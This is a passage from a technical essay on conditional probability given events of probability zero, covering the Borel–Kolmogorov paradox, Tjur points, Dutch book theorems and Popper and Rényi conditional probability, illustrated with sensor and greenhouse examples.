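One natural candidate is the limit of the posteriors the agent gets by conditioning on smaller and smaller ranges of readings around 4, each of which has positive probability. Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2015), in *On computability and disintegration*, set out a strict version of this idea, due to the statistician Tue Tjur. The agent uses the ratio formula to condition on any set of readings that has positive probability and lies close to 4. The set could be an interval, an interval with holes, or a set that doesn't contain 4 itself. If the posteriors approach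 one distribution as the sets move closer to 4, however we choose the sets, that distribution is the posterior at 4, and 4 is a "Tjur point".

The power meter passes at a reading of 4, because any set of readings close to 4 corresponds to currents near 2 and their mirror images near −2, with equal probability, so the limit is always one half on each root. It also passes at a reading of 0, where the limit puts all the probability on a current of 0. The density formula breaks down there because the density of Z grows without bound near 0. The strip and the wedge can't give conflicting answers for the same measurement, because the agent may shrink only sets of readings, and a strip around the diagonal is a set of differences while a wedge is a set of ratios.

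The other candidate is continuity, the requirement that nearby readings should lead to nearby posteriors. Ackerman and colleagues prove that this requirement leaves at most one posterior at any reading in the support. Suppose two correct rules are both continuous at such a reading but disagree there. By continuity, they also disagree at all readings close enough to it, and together those readings have positive probability because the original reading is in the support. This is impossible, because two correct rules can disagree only on a set of readings with probability zero. The requirement therefore excludes the rule with the odd posterior at 42 minutes, which is discontinuous there.

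The two candidates are nearly the same. If the measurement is a continuous function of the hidden state, Ackerman and colleagues show under mild conditions that every reading in a set of probability one is a Tjur point if and only if some disintegration is continuous on that set. *On Conditioning Brownian Particles to Coalesce* (2020) gives a matching result for individual readings. The limits along all admissible sequences agree at a reading if and only if some version of the posterior is continuous there.

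None of this requires densities. *Continuous Disintegrations of Gaussian Processes* (2010) gives a sufficient condition for continuity when the observation is a signal recorded over time. A robot's sensors supply something closer to such a signal than to a single number.

Both candidates can fail when a density in the model jumps at the observed value. Suppose a safety device prevents positive currents above 2 amperes but doesn't limit negative ones. The two directions are still equally probable for readings just below 4, but only a negative current can produce a reading just above 4. The limit at exactly 4 therefore depends on how the intervals shrink around it. Intervals that extend equally far on both sides give a positive current a probability of 1/3, and intervals that extend twice as far above as below give 1/4. If the densities were continuous, both kinds of interval would give the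 same limit. No version of the posterior is continuous at 4, so requiring continuity doesn't determine the answer either.

The limit can also fail at a reading that has positive probability. Suppose the meter sticks at 4 one time in ten, whatever the current is. A reading of exactly 4 then almost certainly means that the meter has stuck, so the ratio formula leaves the agent's beliefs about the current unchanged. Readings of 3.999 or 4.001 still indicate currents close to 2 or −2. The reading 4 isn't a Tjur point, but the ratio formula still gives its posterior. A designer should therefore use continuity to choose a posterior only where the ratio formula doesn't give one, because smoothing the posterior across 4 would hide the meter's fault.

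For models with no continuous version, Ackerman and colleagues describe a weaker limit. It uses only sets from a fixed collection, such as intervals, that contain the reading and fill at least some fixed share of the balls that enclose them. With a suitable collection, the limit for each event exists at almost every reading, but its value can depend on the collection. Wacker's proposal for a canonical posterior at each reading is similar, since it relies on a lemma about averages over shrinking balls. At the readings where the limit isn't guaranteed, there may be none, and *Towards Machine Wald* (2015) warns that an estimate can then keep oscillating as the measurement becomes more precise.

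A jump in the posterior at one threshold does an agent little harm, since it will almost never read exactly that value. A model with jumps everywhere is worse, because a slightly better sensor could then change the posterior by a large amount at any reading.

### Does this make Bayesian inference inconsistent?

Mosegaard and Curtis (2024), in *Inconsistency and Acausality in Bayesian Inference for Physical Problems*, think the problem with null events is much more fundamental. They call conditional densities inadmissible and conclude that Bayes' theorem is inadmissible too, except in discrete spaces. If they are right, almost every world model with a continuous sensor updates wrongly.

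Their main example is a small tomography problem in which two rays cross a medium made of two blocks with unknown wave speeds v1 and v2. With a uniform prior and uniform errors, the travel times leave a flat posterior over a region of the (v1, v2) plane. They then add the condition v1 = v2. The density of v1 along this line is constant if they work in velocities and proportional to v1² if they work in slownesses, as in Zhao and colleagues' example, where v1 was twice v2.

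Yan and colleagues argue that the contradiction enters only at the second step. The first step, conditioning on the travel times, is legitimate and gives equivalent posteriors in velocities and slownesses. The second step conditions on v1 = v2, a null event, without specifying a measurement. Each answer is correct for a different measurement. The constant density is the posterior after measuring a velocity difference of 0, and the other density is the posterior after measuring a slowness difference of 0.

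Mosegaard and Curtis obtain both densities by a common shortcut, which is to take the values of the joint density on the line and rescale them. Da Costa and colleagues call this folklore in machine learning and show that it can fail badly. In their example, the prior is a standard bell curve on the plane and the instrument measures x1² + 4x2², so each level set is an ellipse. For a reading of 1, the shortcut makes the ends of the short axis the most probable points. The true conditional density includes the gradient factor, so it is lowest there and highest at the ends of the long axis. The shortcut is safe when the measurement is linear in the chosen variables, which is why each of the two seismic calculations gives a correct answer to a different question.

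To support the larger claim, Mosegaard and Curtis draw a plane with one axis for an unknown parameter and one for a datum, so that an observed value of the datum is a line. They then deform the grid around the line, without changing the line or the grid on it. This changes the conditional density along the line, but the new coordinate mixes the datum with the unknown parameter. Away from the line, its level sets differ from those of the datum, and a sensor that measures the datum doesn't measure the new coordinate. Rescaling only the datum, or only the parameter, changes neither the level sets nor the posterior. The argument shows that two different measurements can share a level set, as the two power meters do, but it gives no reason to distrust a posterior based on a reading from a known sensor.

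Mosegaard and Curtis also present examples in which only the data change scale. In one, the analyst estimates the size of the measurement error from three data values. The best estimate is 0.467 on the original scale, 1.03 after replacing the first value by its tangent, and 1.5 after squaring it. Yan and colleagues are right that the discrepancy comes from the Jacobian, which Mosegaard and Curtis evaluate at the value the model predicts instead of the value the instrument recorded. At the recorded value, the Jacobian is a constant and cancels, so the estimate is 0.467 on all three scales. In their reply of April 2026, Mosegaard and Curtis rederive their result from what they call the standard likelihood, but they repeat the error by treating a density for the noise-free value as the density of the reading.

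Yan and colleagues also concede that the highest point of a posterior density moves under a change of variables, so an agent that reports only the peak gives answers that depend on the parametrization. They see this as a defect of the peak as an estimate, and the posterior itself isn't affected.

In the April reply, Mosegaard and Curtis also insist, with their meteorite example in mind, that a physical result shouldn't depend on which family of circles a mathematician picks. Avoiding this dependence would require either a description that adds no information of its own or a sigma-algebra determined by the physics, and they believe neither exists. They also say they made the tomography example inconsistent on purpose, because it copies a widely used method.

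In October 2026 Yan and colleagues replied that the process of observation determines which sigma-algebra to use. If an observer finds out which meridian a family of meteorites will hit, the possible findings are the meridians, which leaves no choice of sigma-algebra. This settles the choice for sensor readings, as long as the model describes the sensor correctly.

Conditioning on a measurement doesn't help when nobody has measured anything. Scientists often impose an exact law on a model, such as the equality of two speeds, without having measured a difference of 0. Mosegaard and Curtis have identified a real hazard in these cases. Yan and colleagues recommend putting the belief into the model instead. Their single-velocity model suits a modeller who is sure the speeds are equal. A modeller who is unsure can compare two models or give the equality a positive probability. One who thinks the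 speeds are similar but not equal can use a prior in which they are correlated.

This advice removes the inconsistency, but the modeller still has to choose a distribution. A model with a single speed needs a prior for that speed, and its density could be constant or proportional to v1². The modeller also has to choose a distribution in Yan and colleagues' other reading of the meteorite example, in which the observer learns only whether the meteorites will hit one particular circle. They note that this reading makes sense if the circle is special enough to have had positive probability from the start. The ratio formula then applies, but the modeller must already have specified how the impacts are spread along the circle.

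## Is it a defect that the update depends on the question asked?

Suppose two agents share the model of the two greenhouse beds. One agent's instrument shows the difference X1 − X2, and the other's shows the ratio X1/X2. The first instrument reads exactly 0 and the second exactly 1, so both agents know that the beds are equally warm. Both follow Kolmogorov's rule correctly, but the first agent now gives a probability of 0.52 that the first bed is within half a degree of its target, and the second gives 0.22.

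The update can't depend on the question asked when the observation has positive probability. The program that read "cold" gave a broken heater a probability of 0.61, and it would have done the same if its sensor could report only "cold" or "not cold". The ratio formula depends only on the event that occurred, so the other possible readings make no difference. They matter only for null events, and the statisticians Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld found this dependence unacceptable. In a passage quoted in *The Borel-Kolmogorov paradox is your paradox too* (Meehan and Zhang, 2020), they object that a statistician who learns that X = Y must still determine the distribution of X.

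### Different questions, different answers

Rescorla's *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization* cites the philosophers Gyenis, Hofer-Szabó and Rédei as defenders of Kolmogorov's approach. They call the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox a pseudo-paradox. On their view, an agent that measures longitude and an agent that measures latitude face different problems, even if both learn that the point lies on the same great circle. It would be paradoxical if merely renaming the outcomes changed the posterior, but renaming leaves the posterior the same, just as changing the power meter's units did.

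They also explain that the even distribution along a great circle looks like the only right one because we have rotations in mind, and rotations are not part of probability theory. A suitable one-to-one relabelling that preserves every probability turns the uniform distribution on the sphere into the uniform distribution on the numbers between 0 and 1. The great circle then becomes a probability-zero set of numbers, with no visible symmetry to suggest how an agent should spread its belief over it.

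A program that has to scatter points evenly over a globe can place them along meridians or along circles of latitude, and the correct distribution depends on which it uses. If it picks a meridian at random and spreads the points evenly along it, they crowd together near the poles, so it has to use a density proportional to the cosine of latitude. If it uses circles of latitude, it has to spread the points evenly along each circle.

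Wacker objects to how the three philosophers construct the posterior. In their construction, the agent first gives new probabilities to the events that the measurement can reveal, such as probability 1 to the observed circle. It then extends them to all other events by averaging the conditional probabilities with these new weights. Wacker points out that this second step is not well defined if the new weights give positive probability to an event that had prior probability zero (that is, if the new distribution is not absolutely continuous with respect to the prior). In the circle example, all the weight is on a null set, where the conditional probabilities are arbitrary.

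Wacker's example shows that the sigma-algebra doesn't determine the posterior at a single reading, but the construction is still consistent. In the example, a number is uniform between 0 and 1, and the observer learns only whether it is exactly 0. If the answer is "yes", the averaging test allows any posterior. Gyenis and colleagues acknowledge this freedom and use the coordinates of the square or the sphere to pick out a natural version. Wacker argues that no version is consistent, because after a "yes" the event "the number is 0" needs the value 1 and the event "the number is not 0" needs the value 0. But these are different events, so they can have different values, and a posterior that puts all its probability on 0 satisfies both requirements.

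The pseudo-paradox view faces a harder case if the two greenhouse agents pool their readings, so that they know both the difference and the ratio of the temperatures. If the beds differ, this pair of numbers determines both temperatures exactly. Only the pair (0, 1) leaves a whole line of possibilities. Because that pair is a single reading with probability zero, Kolmogorov's rule allows any posterior on the line, so the agents together have no definite answer, although each had one alone. Continuity doesn't help, because pairs close to (0, 1) can come from points all along the line.

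Real instruments would give them one. If the difference is accurate to within 0.1 degrees and the ratio to within 0.1, the pooled evidence is the overlap of the strip and the wedges. The ratio formula then gives a probability of about 0.24 that the first bed is within half a degree of its target. If the difference is accurate to within 0.01 degrees, the probability is about 0.49. So the agents need to know how accurate the instruments are relative to each other, and the model with exact readings leaves that out.

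### One event under two descriptions

Rescorla (2015), in *Some epistemological ramifications of the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox*, defends the dependence in another way, by treating the paradox as a Frege case (named after the logician Gottlob Frege). "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name Venus, but someone who doesn't know this can rationally believe something about Hesperus without believing it about Phosphorus. Rescorla argues that an agent's probabilities can likewise rationally depend on how it represents an event, such as whether it thinks of a great circle as an equator or as two meridians joined together.

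The comparison only partly fits the greenhouse case. Someone who learns that Hesperus is Phosphorus no longer has a reason to believe different things about them. The greenhouse agents knew from the start that a difference of 0 means a ratio of 1, and their beliefs still differ. It seems more natural to say that the agents have different evidence, since each knows which other readings its own instrument could have shown.

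### Two projectiles

Beliefs may depend on how an agent represents an event, but it is harder to accept that chances, the probabilities that belong to physical processes, do too. Meehan and Zhang imagine two projectiles about to hit separate obstacles. Their speeds after impact, X and Y, are independent, and each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 metre per second. What is the chance that the first projectile is fast (above half a metre per second), given that the two speeds are the same?

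Meehan and Zhang state two attractive principles. Uniqueness holds that this chance is well defined and that we can determine it from the set-up as described. Equivalence holds that if another event necessarily occurs exactly when the speeds are the same, conditioning on that event gives the same chance.

"The difference is 0" and "the ratio is 1" are both equivalent to "the speeds are the same", but, as with the greenhouse beds, they lead to different answers. Shrinking a band of differences around 0 gives a chance of 1/2 that the first projectile is fast. Shrinking a band of ratios around 1 favours higher speeds (the density of X is then 2x) and gives 3/4. By Equivalence, both numbers are the chance of "fast" given "same speed", but by Uniqueness there is only one such chance.

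Meehan and Zhang dispute that the difference is the natural measure of closeness. They give the example of two counties whose populations grow from 10 and 20 to 100 and 110. The difference is 10 in both years, but the populations seem closer in the second. They also imagine a people, the Logarians, who measure speed on a logarithmic scale. When Logarians compare two speeds by their difference, they are comparing what we would call the ratio.

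Another reply appeals to independence. If two fair dice show the same number, each number is still equally likely. The speeds are also independent and uniform, so learning that they match should not change their probabilities, and the chance should be 1/2. A match does change the probabilities when the distribution is uneven. If two coins each land heads 60% of the time and they match, the probability that both are heads is 0.36/0.52, or about 0.69. Meehan and Zhang prove both the uniform and the uneven case for matches with positive probability.

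But the pattern leads to a contradiction when matches have probability zero. A projectile's kinetic energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so the two energies are not uniformly distributed, and a match between them should be informative. If the projectiles have the same mass, their energies match if and only if their speeds do. The pattern therefore implies that the same match is both informative and uninformative.

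We can see the conflict in rounded data. If we sort each speed into four equal bins and both projectiles fall into the same bin, the chance that the first is fast is 1/2. If we use four equal bins of kinetic energy instead, the chance is 0.26. With a thousand energy bins it is about 0.13, and it falls towards zero as the bins get narrower.

Meehan and Zhang keep Equivalence and reject Uniqueness. They think there is one true chance, which depends on physical features that the description of the set-up leaves out. They illustrate such a feature with a 1959 example by Mark Kac and David Slepian. A particle moves randomly along a line, and at any time its position and velocity are independent and follow bell curves. The problem is to find the chance that its velocity is above 1/2, given that it is at point a at time 0.

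If we fix the time and shrink the range of positions around a, the answer is 0.31, the same as without the condition. If we fix the position and shrink a range of times, fast particles count for more, because they are more likely to cross a within a short time. Meehan and Zhang put this second answer at 0.47, although weighting the velocities by speed gives 0.44. They prefer the second answer to 0.31 because it matches the share of crossings of a, in a long record of the particle's motion, at which the velocity is above 1/2.

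However, the same record also supports the first answer. Suppose a camera photographs the particle at regular intervals, and we keep the pictures in which it is very close to a. The velocity is above 1/2 in about 31% of them. A light beam at a that registers each crossing would give the other frequency. The frequency therefore depends on the detector, so frequencies don't single out one true chance.

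Meehan and Zhang also worry about ordinary scientific inferences. In a 1999 model of a gamma-ray camera, researchers inferred from the independence of two scattering angles that learning the exact value of one does not change the distribution of the other. Kolmogorov's rule gives the same result for a detector that measures the first angle, so the paradox is no reason to distrust the inference.

A different mathematical theory, which takes conditional probability as basic, satisfies Equivalence automatically, but it doesn't determine which conditional probability function to use. Meehan and Zhang note that for every answer we can get from a shrinking band, such a theory allows a conditional probability function that gives that answer.

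### What a bookmaker could exploit

Philosophers often test an update rule by asking whether a bookmaker could exploit an agent that follows it. A Dutch book is a set of bets that the agent finds acceptable but that together guarantee it a loss. Suppose an agent measures the longitude of an object on the globe and then, by symmetry, spreads its belief evenly along the meridian. Before the measurement, it gives a probability of 1/2 that the object is within 30 degrees of the equator, so it pays 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is. After the measurement, whatever the longitude, it gives a probability of 1/3 and sells the ticket back for 33 cents. The bookmaker can guarantee this 17-cent loss without knowing where the object is.

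Rescorla proves that a bookmaker can do this to any agent whose update rule fails Kolmogorov's averaging test. If the rule fails for some event A, there is a set G of readings with positive probability for which the agent's new probability of A differs from Kolmogorov's. Suppose it is lower. The bookmaker then proceeds in three steps:

1. Before the reading, the bookmaker sells the agent a bet on A, which is off if the reading falls outside G. The price is Kolmogorov's probability of A for whatever reading arrives. By the averaging property, the agent considers this fair.
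2. If the reading falls in G, the bookmaker buys the bet back at the agent's new, lower price.
3. A side bet on G, made at the start, spreads the loss so that the agent loses something whatever the reading is.

Rescorla also proves the converse, that no such scheme works against an agent that follows Kolmogorov's rule. The average of the gains such an agent will expect after each possible reading equals the gain it expects now. So if a package of bets were certain to lose, the agent would have expected from the start to lose on it.

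These theorems weaken the complaint that the update depends on the question asked. An agent could avoid this dependence by giving every great circle the even distribution, regardless of how it learned which circle the object was on. But anyone who knew that the agent was measuring longitude could then win money from it.

The theorems take the measurement as given, so they don't help someone who has only heard that the beds are equally warm. They also don't determine the posterior at a single reading. A bookmaker could exploit the odd posterior for a 42-minute wait only if the wait lasted exactly 42 minutes, which the agent assigns probability zero. Rescorla thinks an agent can reasonably ignore this risk, and doubts that practical considerations could determine posteriors any more precisely than Kolmogorov's theory does.

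Rescorla doesn't claim that the theorems show rationality requires the rule. A guaranteed loss is a practical defect, and philosophers disagree about whether it shows a flaw in the beliefs themselves. The theorems also assume that probabilities add up over infinite lists of events, an assumption that some critics of Kolmogorov's theory reject.

### Posteriors that ignore the evidence

For some sigma-algebras, Kolmogorov's rule even allows an observer to give probability zero to what it has just learned. Suppose a number is uniform between 0 and 1, and an observer learns, for every countable set of numbers, whether the number is in it. A single number is a countable set, so the observer learns exactly which number it is. The sigma-algebra consists of the countable sets and their complements. These all have probability 0 or 1, so a rule that never changes the prior passes the averaging test,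 but it gives probability zero to the number the observer has learned.

A conditional distribution is improper if it fails to give probability one to something the agent has learned. *Non-Factive Kolmogorov Conditionalization* (Rescorla, 2023) reviews the main results. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1975 that the conditional distribution must be improper for at least some outcomes if a countable list of events generates all the events in the model but no countable list generates the events the agent can learn about. In the example with countable sets, every correct rule is improper at almost every number.

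*Improper Regular Conditional Distributions* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2001) gives conditions under which impropriety takes an extreme form. The conditions apply to the "tail" events of an infinite sequence of coin tosses. These are events that don't depend on any finite number of initial tosses, such as "all but finitely many tosses land heads".

Meehan and Zhang (2020) argue in *Kolmogorov Conditionalizers Can Be Dutch Booked* that a bookmaker can easily exploit an agent with an improper rule. After learning that the number is 0.3, for instance, the agent would give away a ticket that pays a dollar if the number is 0.3. They call such agents "evidentially uncertain", meaning that the agents plan to be less than certain of evidence they have already received. Meehan and Zhang propose a stricter norm, Kolmogorov–Blackwell conditionalization. In Rescorla's statement of their result,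 an agent is safe from Dutch books exactly when it follows Kolmogorov's rule and its posteriors are proper at almost every outcome.

This doesn't contradict Rescorla's converse theorem, because the two results allow the bookmaker different strategies. Rescorla admits only strategies whose payouts an onlooker could work out, in a precise technical sense, from the information that arrived and the events that occurred. A ticket on "whichever number the agent learns" fails this test for the sigma-algebra of countable sets. Meehan and Zhang allow the ticket because they assume that the evidence is true. Rescorla replies that a bookmaker can't collect without being able to tell who won. This reply seems strained here, because both sides know the number.

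Rescorla's better reply, which follows Easwaran, is that no agent remotely like us could have evidence of this kind. An agent with such evidence would have to keep track of uncountably many separate propositions, with no countable list from which the rest follow.

### Ordinary sensors and false readings

Ordinary sensors don't produce the extreme case. If a sensor reports a number, the events "the reading is below q", for every fraction q, form a countable list that generates everything the agent can learn from it. The same is true of several sensors together, and of a continuous signal, whose values at a countable set of times determine the rest. Seidenfeld and colleagues note that when such a list exists, the posterior is proper for almost every reading. The observer in the example with countable sets had no such list, and its sigma-algebra didn't include the event "the number is below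 1/2".

A few readings with probability zero can still be exceptions, and these matter more if the agent can be certain of something false. Rescorla's 2018 theorems assume that whatever the agent learns is true, but a navigator can mismeasure the distance to a landmark and be certain of the wrong figure. If a world model has separate variables for the temperature and the reading, ordinary sensor noise doesn't make the agent certain of something false, because the model already allows for noise. The agent would have to be wrong about the reading itself, perhaps because of a transmission fault.

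Rescorla's "non-factive" theorems cover such mistakes. The bookmaker now shares the agent's false certainty, and a Dutch book must make the agent lose under every combination of what it believes it learned and what is true. Rescorla proves that such a book exists against any proper update rule that fails the averaging test, but not against Kolmogorov's rule. The agent on the globe, for example, loses its 17 cents even if it is wrong about the longitude, because the ticket depends only on the latitude.

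If every reading were true, an agent could ignore a set of readings with probability zero at which its rule was improper, since it would be certain that none of them would arrive. But a fault or an adversary could make the agent certain of one of these readings. The agent then couldn't follow its rule, because the rule would give that reading a probability below one.

Designers can avoid this by using separate variables for the hidden state and the reading, as most scientific models do. Rescorla shows that, with separate variables, some version of the posterior is proper at every possible reading if the model's outcomes form a standard Borel space. If the reading is a function of the hidden state, there may be no such version. For example, none exists when the reading's possible values don't form a Borel set, which is a set that can be built from intervals by repeatedly taking complements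 and countable unions.

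## Can conditional probabilities be taken as basic?

The two greenhouse agents disagreed because each had to consider the other readings its instrument could have shown. They could ignore those readings if their world model already contained a conditional probability for every pair of events, including pairs where the condition has probability zero. P(A given B) would then be a basic part of the model, and the ordinary probability of A would be the probability of A given something certain. Karl Popper, Bruno de Finetti and Alfréd Rényi each developed a theory of this kind in the twentieth century.

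### Hájek's case against the ratio

People were using the idea of "the probability of A, given B" to learn, decide and weigh evidence before mathematicians wrote down the ratio formula, P(A and B)/P(B). Hájek therefore treats the formula as an analysis of a familiar idea rather than the definition of a new symbol, so counterexamples can refute it.

The counterexamples are cases in which the conditional probability seems obvious but the ratio doesn't exist. This can happen when the condition has probability zero or when someone's opinion about it is vague. For example, someone may have no precise probability that a Democrat will win the next US presidential election, but still give exactly 1/2 to an unrelated coin landing heads if a Democrat wins. Someone may also refuse to assign any probability to their own free choice while having definite views about what would follow from it. Hájek's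 "Four Horn theorem" shows that such problems are unavoidable when there are uncountably many possibilities, because any probability assignment gives uncountably many of them a probability that is zero, infinitesimal or vague, or no probability at all.

Hájek concludes that the ratio formula is only a constraint on conditional probability. When P(A and B) and P(B) are both precise and P(B) is above zero, P(A given B) has to equal their ratio. In other cases its value has to come from another source, so Hájek would take conditional probability as primitive and define unconditional probability from it.

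Easwaran thinks most of these cases can be handled without such a reversal. We can represent a vague opinion by a set of precise probability functions, each of which gives 1/2 for the coin by the ratio formula. A free choice may be part of the background that a probability function presupposes, rather than an event to which it assigns a probability. That leaves events with probability zero, which Easwaran considers the strongest case for the reversal, although Hájek puts less weight on them. Even here the argument is incomplete, because once we specify the measurement, Kolmogorov's rule recovers almost all the missing conditional probabilities from the prior. The case for primitive conditional probabilities therefore depends largely on how much we dislike having to specify the measurement.

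### The axioms

Popper assigned probabilities to sentences, and required the following for all sentences A, B and C:

1. Not all conditional probabilities are equal.
2. If A and B have the same probability under every condition, then they also have the same effect as conditions.
3. P(A given A) is the same number for every A.
4. P(A and B, given C) is at most P(A given C).
5. P(A and B, given C) = P(A, given B and C) × P(B given C).
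6. P(A given B) and P(not-A given B) add up to P(B given B), unless every sentence has that same probability given B.

The number in the third axiom turns out to be 1. The fifth axiom replaces the ratio formula. If C is a logical truth and B has positive probability, we can divide both sides by P(B) to recover that formula. If B has probability zero, the axiom becomes 0 = P(A given B) × 0, which holds for any value of P(A given B).

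The sixth axiom makes an exception for contradictions and any other sentences the model treats like them, which philosophers call "abnormal". Given an abnormal sentence, every sentence has probability 1, including the negation of the abnormal one. A sentence with probability zero can be normal, and conditioning on it then gives an ordinary posterior. *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability* (2016) notes that Popper functions exist on every sample space, finite or infinite, so the axioms are consistent.

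The second axiom guarantees Meehan and Zhang's Equivalence principle, so "the difference is 0" and "the ratio is 1" can't lead to different posteriors.

Rényi's 1955 theory assigns probabilities to events in a sigma-algebra. The modeller chooses which events can serve as conditions, and the impossible event can't be one of them. For each allowed condition B, the probabilities given B are never negative and add up over countable lists of non-overlapping events, and B itself has probability 1. Popper's fifth axiom must hold whenever all the conditions in it are allowed. Rényi's later books also require the set of allowed conditions to contain the union of any two of its members, and a countable sequence of events that together cover every possibility.

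De Finetti's theory, which Lester Dubins developed in 1975, also uses events. In its "full" version, you can condition on any event except the impossible one, but probabilities only have to add up over finite lists of mutually exclusive events.

| Theory | Allowed conditions | Additivity | Unconditional probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popper | every sentence, though abnormal ones give everything probability 1 | finite | always |
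| Rényi (1955) | the events in a chosen collection | countable | only if the whole space is an allowed condition |
| de Finetti and Dubins (full version) | every event except the impossible one | finite | always |

Popper's theory can't express countable additivity, because its sentences are finite and an infinite "or" is not a sentence. Rényi was mainly interested in a different problem, that of "improper priors". A statistician may want to treat all positions on an endless line as equally likely, which no probability distribution can do. In Rényi's theory, the statistician can exclude the whole line from the allowed conditions and spread probability evenly over any finite stretch, given that the position lies in it. Rényi's later books added an axiom that suits this purpose but rules out conditions with probability zero relative to a larger allowed condition. Easwaran points out that this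 later version of the theory therefore doesn't help with zero-probability events, even though philosophers often mention Popper and Rényi together.

### An ordered list of distributions

In a finite model, we can write a conditional probability function of this kind as a list of distributions. Suppose the greenhouse program's display can show "cold", "mild" or "hot", or go blank. The program gives "hot" and "blank" probability zero, but its list includes two further distributions that it can use if needed.

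| Distribution | Display | Heater works | Heater broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| routine | cold | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| routine | mild | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| overheating | hot | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| display failure | blank | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The program goes down the list until it finds a distribution that gives the condition a positive probability, then applies the ratio formula within that distribution. Given "cold", it uses the routine distribution, and the probability of a broken heater is 0.07/0.12, or about 0.58. The routine distribution gives "hot" zero probability, so for that condition the program moves to the overheating distribution and gets 0.80. Given "blank", it gets 0.10.

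The program follows the order of the distributions strictly, even when it conditions on a disjunction. Given "cold or hot", the probability of a broken heater is again 0.58, because the routine distribution gives "cold or hot" a positive probability, so the program doesn't use the overheating distribution. Given "hot or blank", the probability of a broken heater is 0.80, and the program is certain that the display isn't blank.

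John Kemeny proved in 1955, as Easwaran recounts, that every Popper function on a finite language has this form, with no outcome getting positive probability in two of the distributions. Halpern (2018) explains in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* how to recover the list from the function. We first find the smallest event with probability 1, which contains exactly the outcomes to which the routine distribution gives positive probability. We then condition on everything outside it, find the smallest event with probability 1 given that condition, and repeat with the remaining outcomes until nothing left can serve as a condition. Halpern interprets the list as a series of hypotheses about how the world works, where the agent drops a hypothesis only when it observes something to which that hypothesis gave probability zero.

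The axioms do not constrain the 0.80. A program with the same routine distribution but 0.01 instead of 0.80 would also satisfy all of them.

### Area, length and number of points

The same idea works on a continuum if we replace the list of distributions with a list of measures. A measure assigns sizes to sets and adds up like a probability, but its total can be any amount, including infinity. On a globe we can use area, then length, then the number of points. A country has a positive area, an infinite length (it contains infinitely many non-overlapping curves) and infinitely many points. A smooth coastline has zero area but a finite length. A set of three lighthouses, treated as points, has zero area and zero length but contains three points.

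Each of these sets has exactly one size that is neither zero nor infinite, and the agent uses that one for its ratio:

P(A given B) = size of (A and B) / size of B.

Rényi's *On Conditional Probability Spaces Generated by a Dimensionally Ordered Set of Measures* (1956) sets out the general theory. In a dimensionally ordered family of measures, every allowed condition has a positive, finite size under some measure, and any set with a finite size under one measure has size zero under all the earlier ones. By Rényi's theorem, which Halpern reviews, a conditional probability space comes from such a family if the union of any two allowed conditions is also allowed. Ákos Császár's work covers spaces without that property.

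On the globe, this family gives equal probability to stretches of equal length along any great circle, so the posterior is uniform whether we call the circle a meridian or an equator. But the family doesn't cover every set. An infinitely jagged coastline can have zero area and infinite length, so an agent conditioning on one needs another measure between area and length.

If the prior isn't uniform, we can weight area and length by the prior density. For the two greenhouse beds, the posterior along the line X1 = X2 is then proportional to exp(−x²), so both agents assign a probability of 0.52 to the first bed being within half a degree of its target.

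But they get it because we measured length on a plot of one bed against the other. We could instead plot the first bed against the ratio (leaving out temperatures at which either bed is exactly on target, which have probability zero) and weight length on that plot by the density there. The prior stays the same, but the posterior becomes proportional to |x| exp(−x²), which gives 0.22. This second family also satisfies Rényi's axioms. One of Rényi's 1955 examples is a version of the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox in which the allowed conditions are the meridians and the wedges between them. In that example, the posterior on a meridian follows the cosine rule.

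### Lists and infinitesimals

The earlier discussion of infinitesimals left open how they relate to these other devices. A lexicographic probability system is an ordered list of distributions that may overlap, and an agent compares bets by it the way a dictionary orders words. It first compares their expected values under the leading distribution, and consults the next one only to break a tie. To turn such a list into a single distribution, we can give each later entry an infinitely smaller weight. With ε as an infinitesimal, the greenhouse list becomes

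(1 − ε − ε²) × routine + ε × overheating + ε² × display failure.

"Hot" now has probability ε, and "hot and broken" has probability 0.80ε, so the ratio formula applies again and gives 0.80. Conditional on "cold or hot", the formula gives a number that differs from 0.07/0.12 only by an infinitesimal.

Halpern calls two representations equivalent if they rank all bets in the same order by expected value. In a finite model, every list has an equivalent infinitesimal distribution, and vice versa. In an infinite model, every list still has an equivalent infinitesimal distribution, but some infinitesimal distributions have no equivalent list, even if we require countable additivity.

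A lottery in which every whole number has the same probability ε cannot be written as a list of distributions. Some distribution in the list would be the first to give at least one number a positive probability, and it would have to give every number that same probability. However small the probability was, enough numbers would add up to more than 1. Rényi's families of measures can handle the lottery because the number of elements in a set is a measure whose total can be infinite.

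In a finite model, Popper functions correspond exactly to lists of distributions in which each later distribution covers only outcomes that the earlier ones excluded. Wolfgang Spohn proved in 1986 that this correspondence also holds in infinite models if the probabilities are countably additive. The lottery example shows that it can fail without countable additivity.

The philosopher Vann McGee concluded in 1994 that Popper functions and infinitesimal probabilities "amount to the same thing". Halpern disagrees because the two match one to one only if we ignore infinitesimal differences between conditional probabilities, and those differences can affect choices. Suppose an agent assigns heads a probability of 1/2 + ε, where ε is a positive infinitesimal. It would rather win a dollar on heads than a dollar on tails, but it would switch to tails if that prize were larger by any ordinary amount,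 however small, and no Popper function can represent these preferences.

For an agent that only needs posteriors, infinitesimals seem to add little. Rounding them off gives a Popper function, and the modeller still has to justify giving "hot and broken" a probability of 0.80ε rather than 0.01ε. Infinitesimals also introduce distinctions that are hard to interpret. In one of Halpern's examples, two events each have probability ε. They are independent if they occur together with probability ε² but not if that probability is ε³, yet the ranking of bets is the same in both models.

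Popper functions also complicate independence. Two events usually count as independent if the probability of both occurring equals the product of their probabilities. The events "the thermometer reads exactly 15" and "it reads between 14 and 16" pass this test because the first has probability zero, which makes both sides zero. Learning that the reading is between 14 and 16 does leave the probability of exactly 15 at zero, but learning that it is exactly 15 makes it certain that it is between 14 and 16. In *Declarations of independence*, Fitelson and Hájek (2017) conclude that much of the conventional wisdom about independence needs rethinking, and they recommend a Popperian theory of independence.

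### The cost of uniform great circles

Conglomerability requires an event's probability to lie within the range of its conditional probabilities over any partition, which is a division of the possibilities into non-overlapping cases. So if an agent would assign an event the same probability whatever the answer to some question, it should already assign the event that probability.

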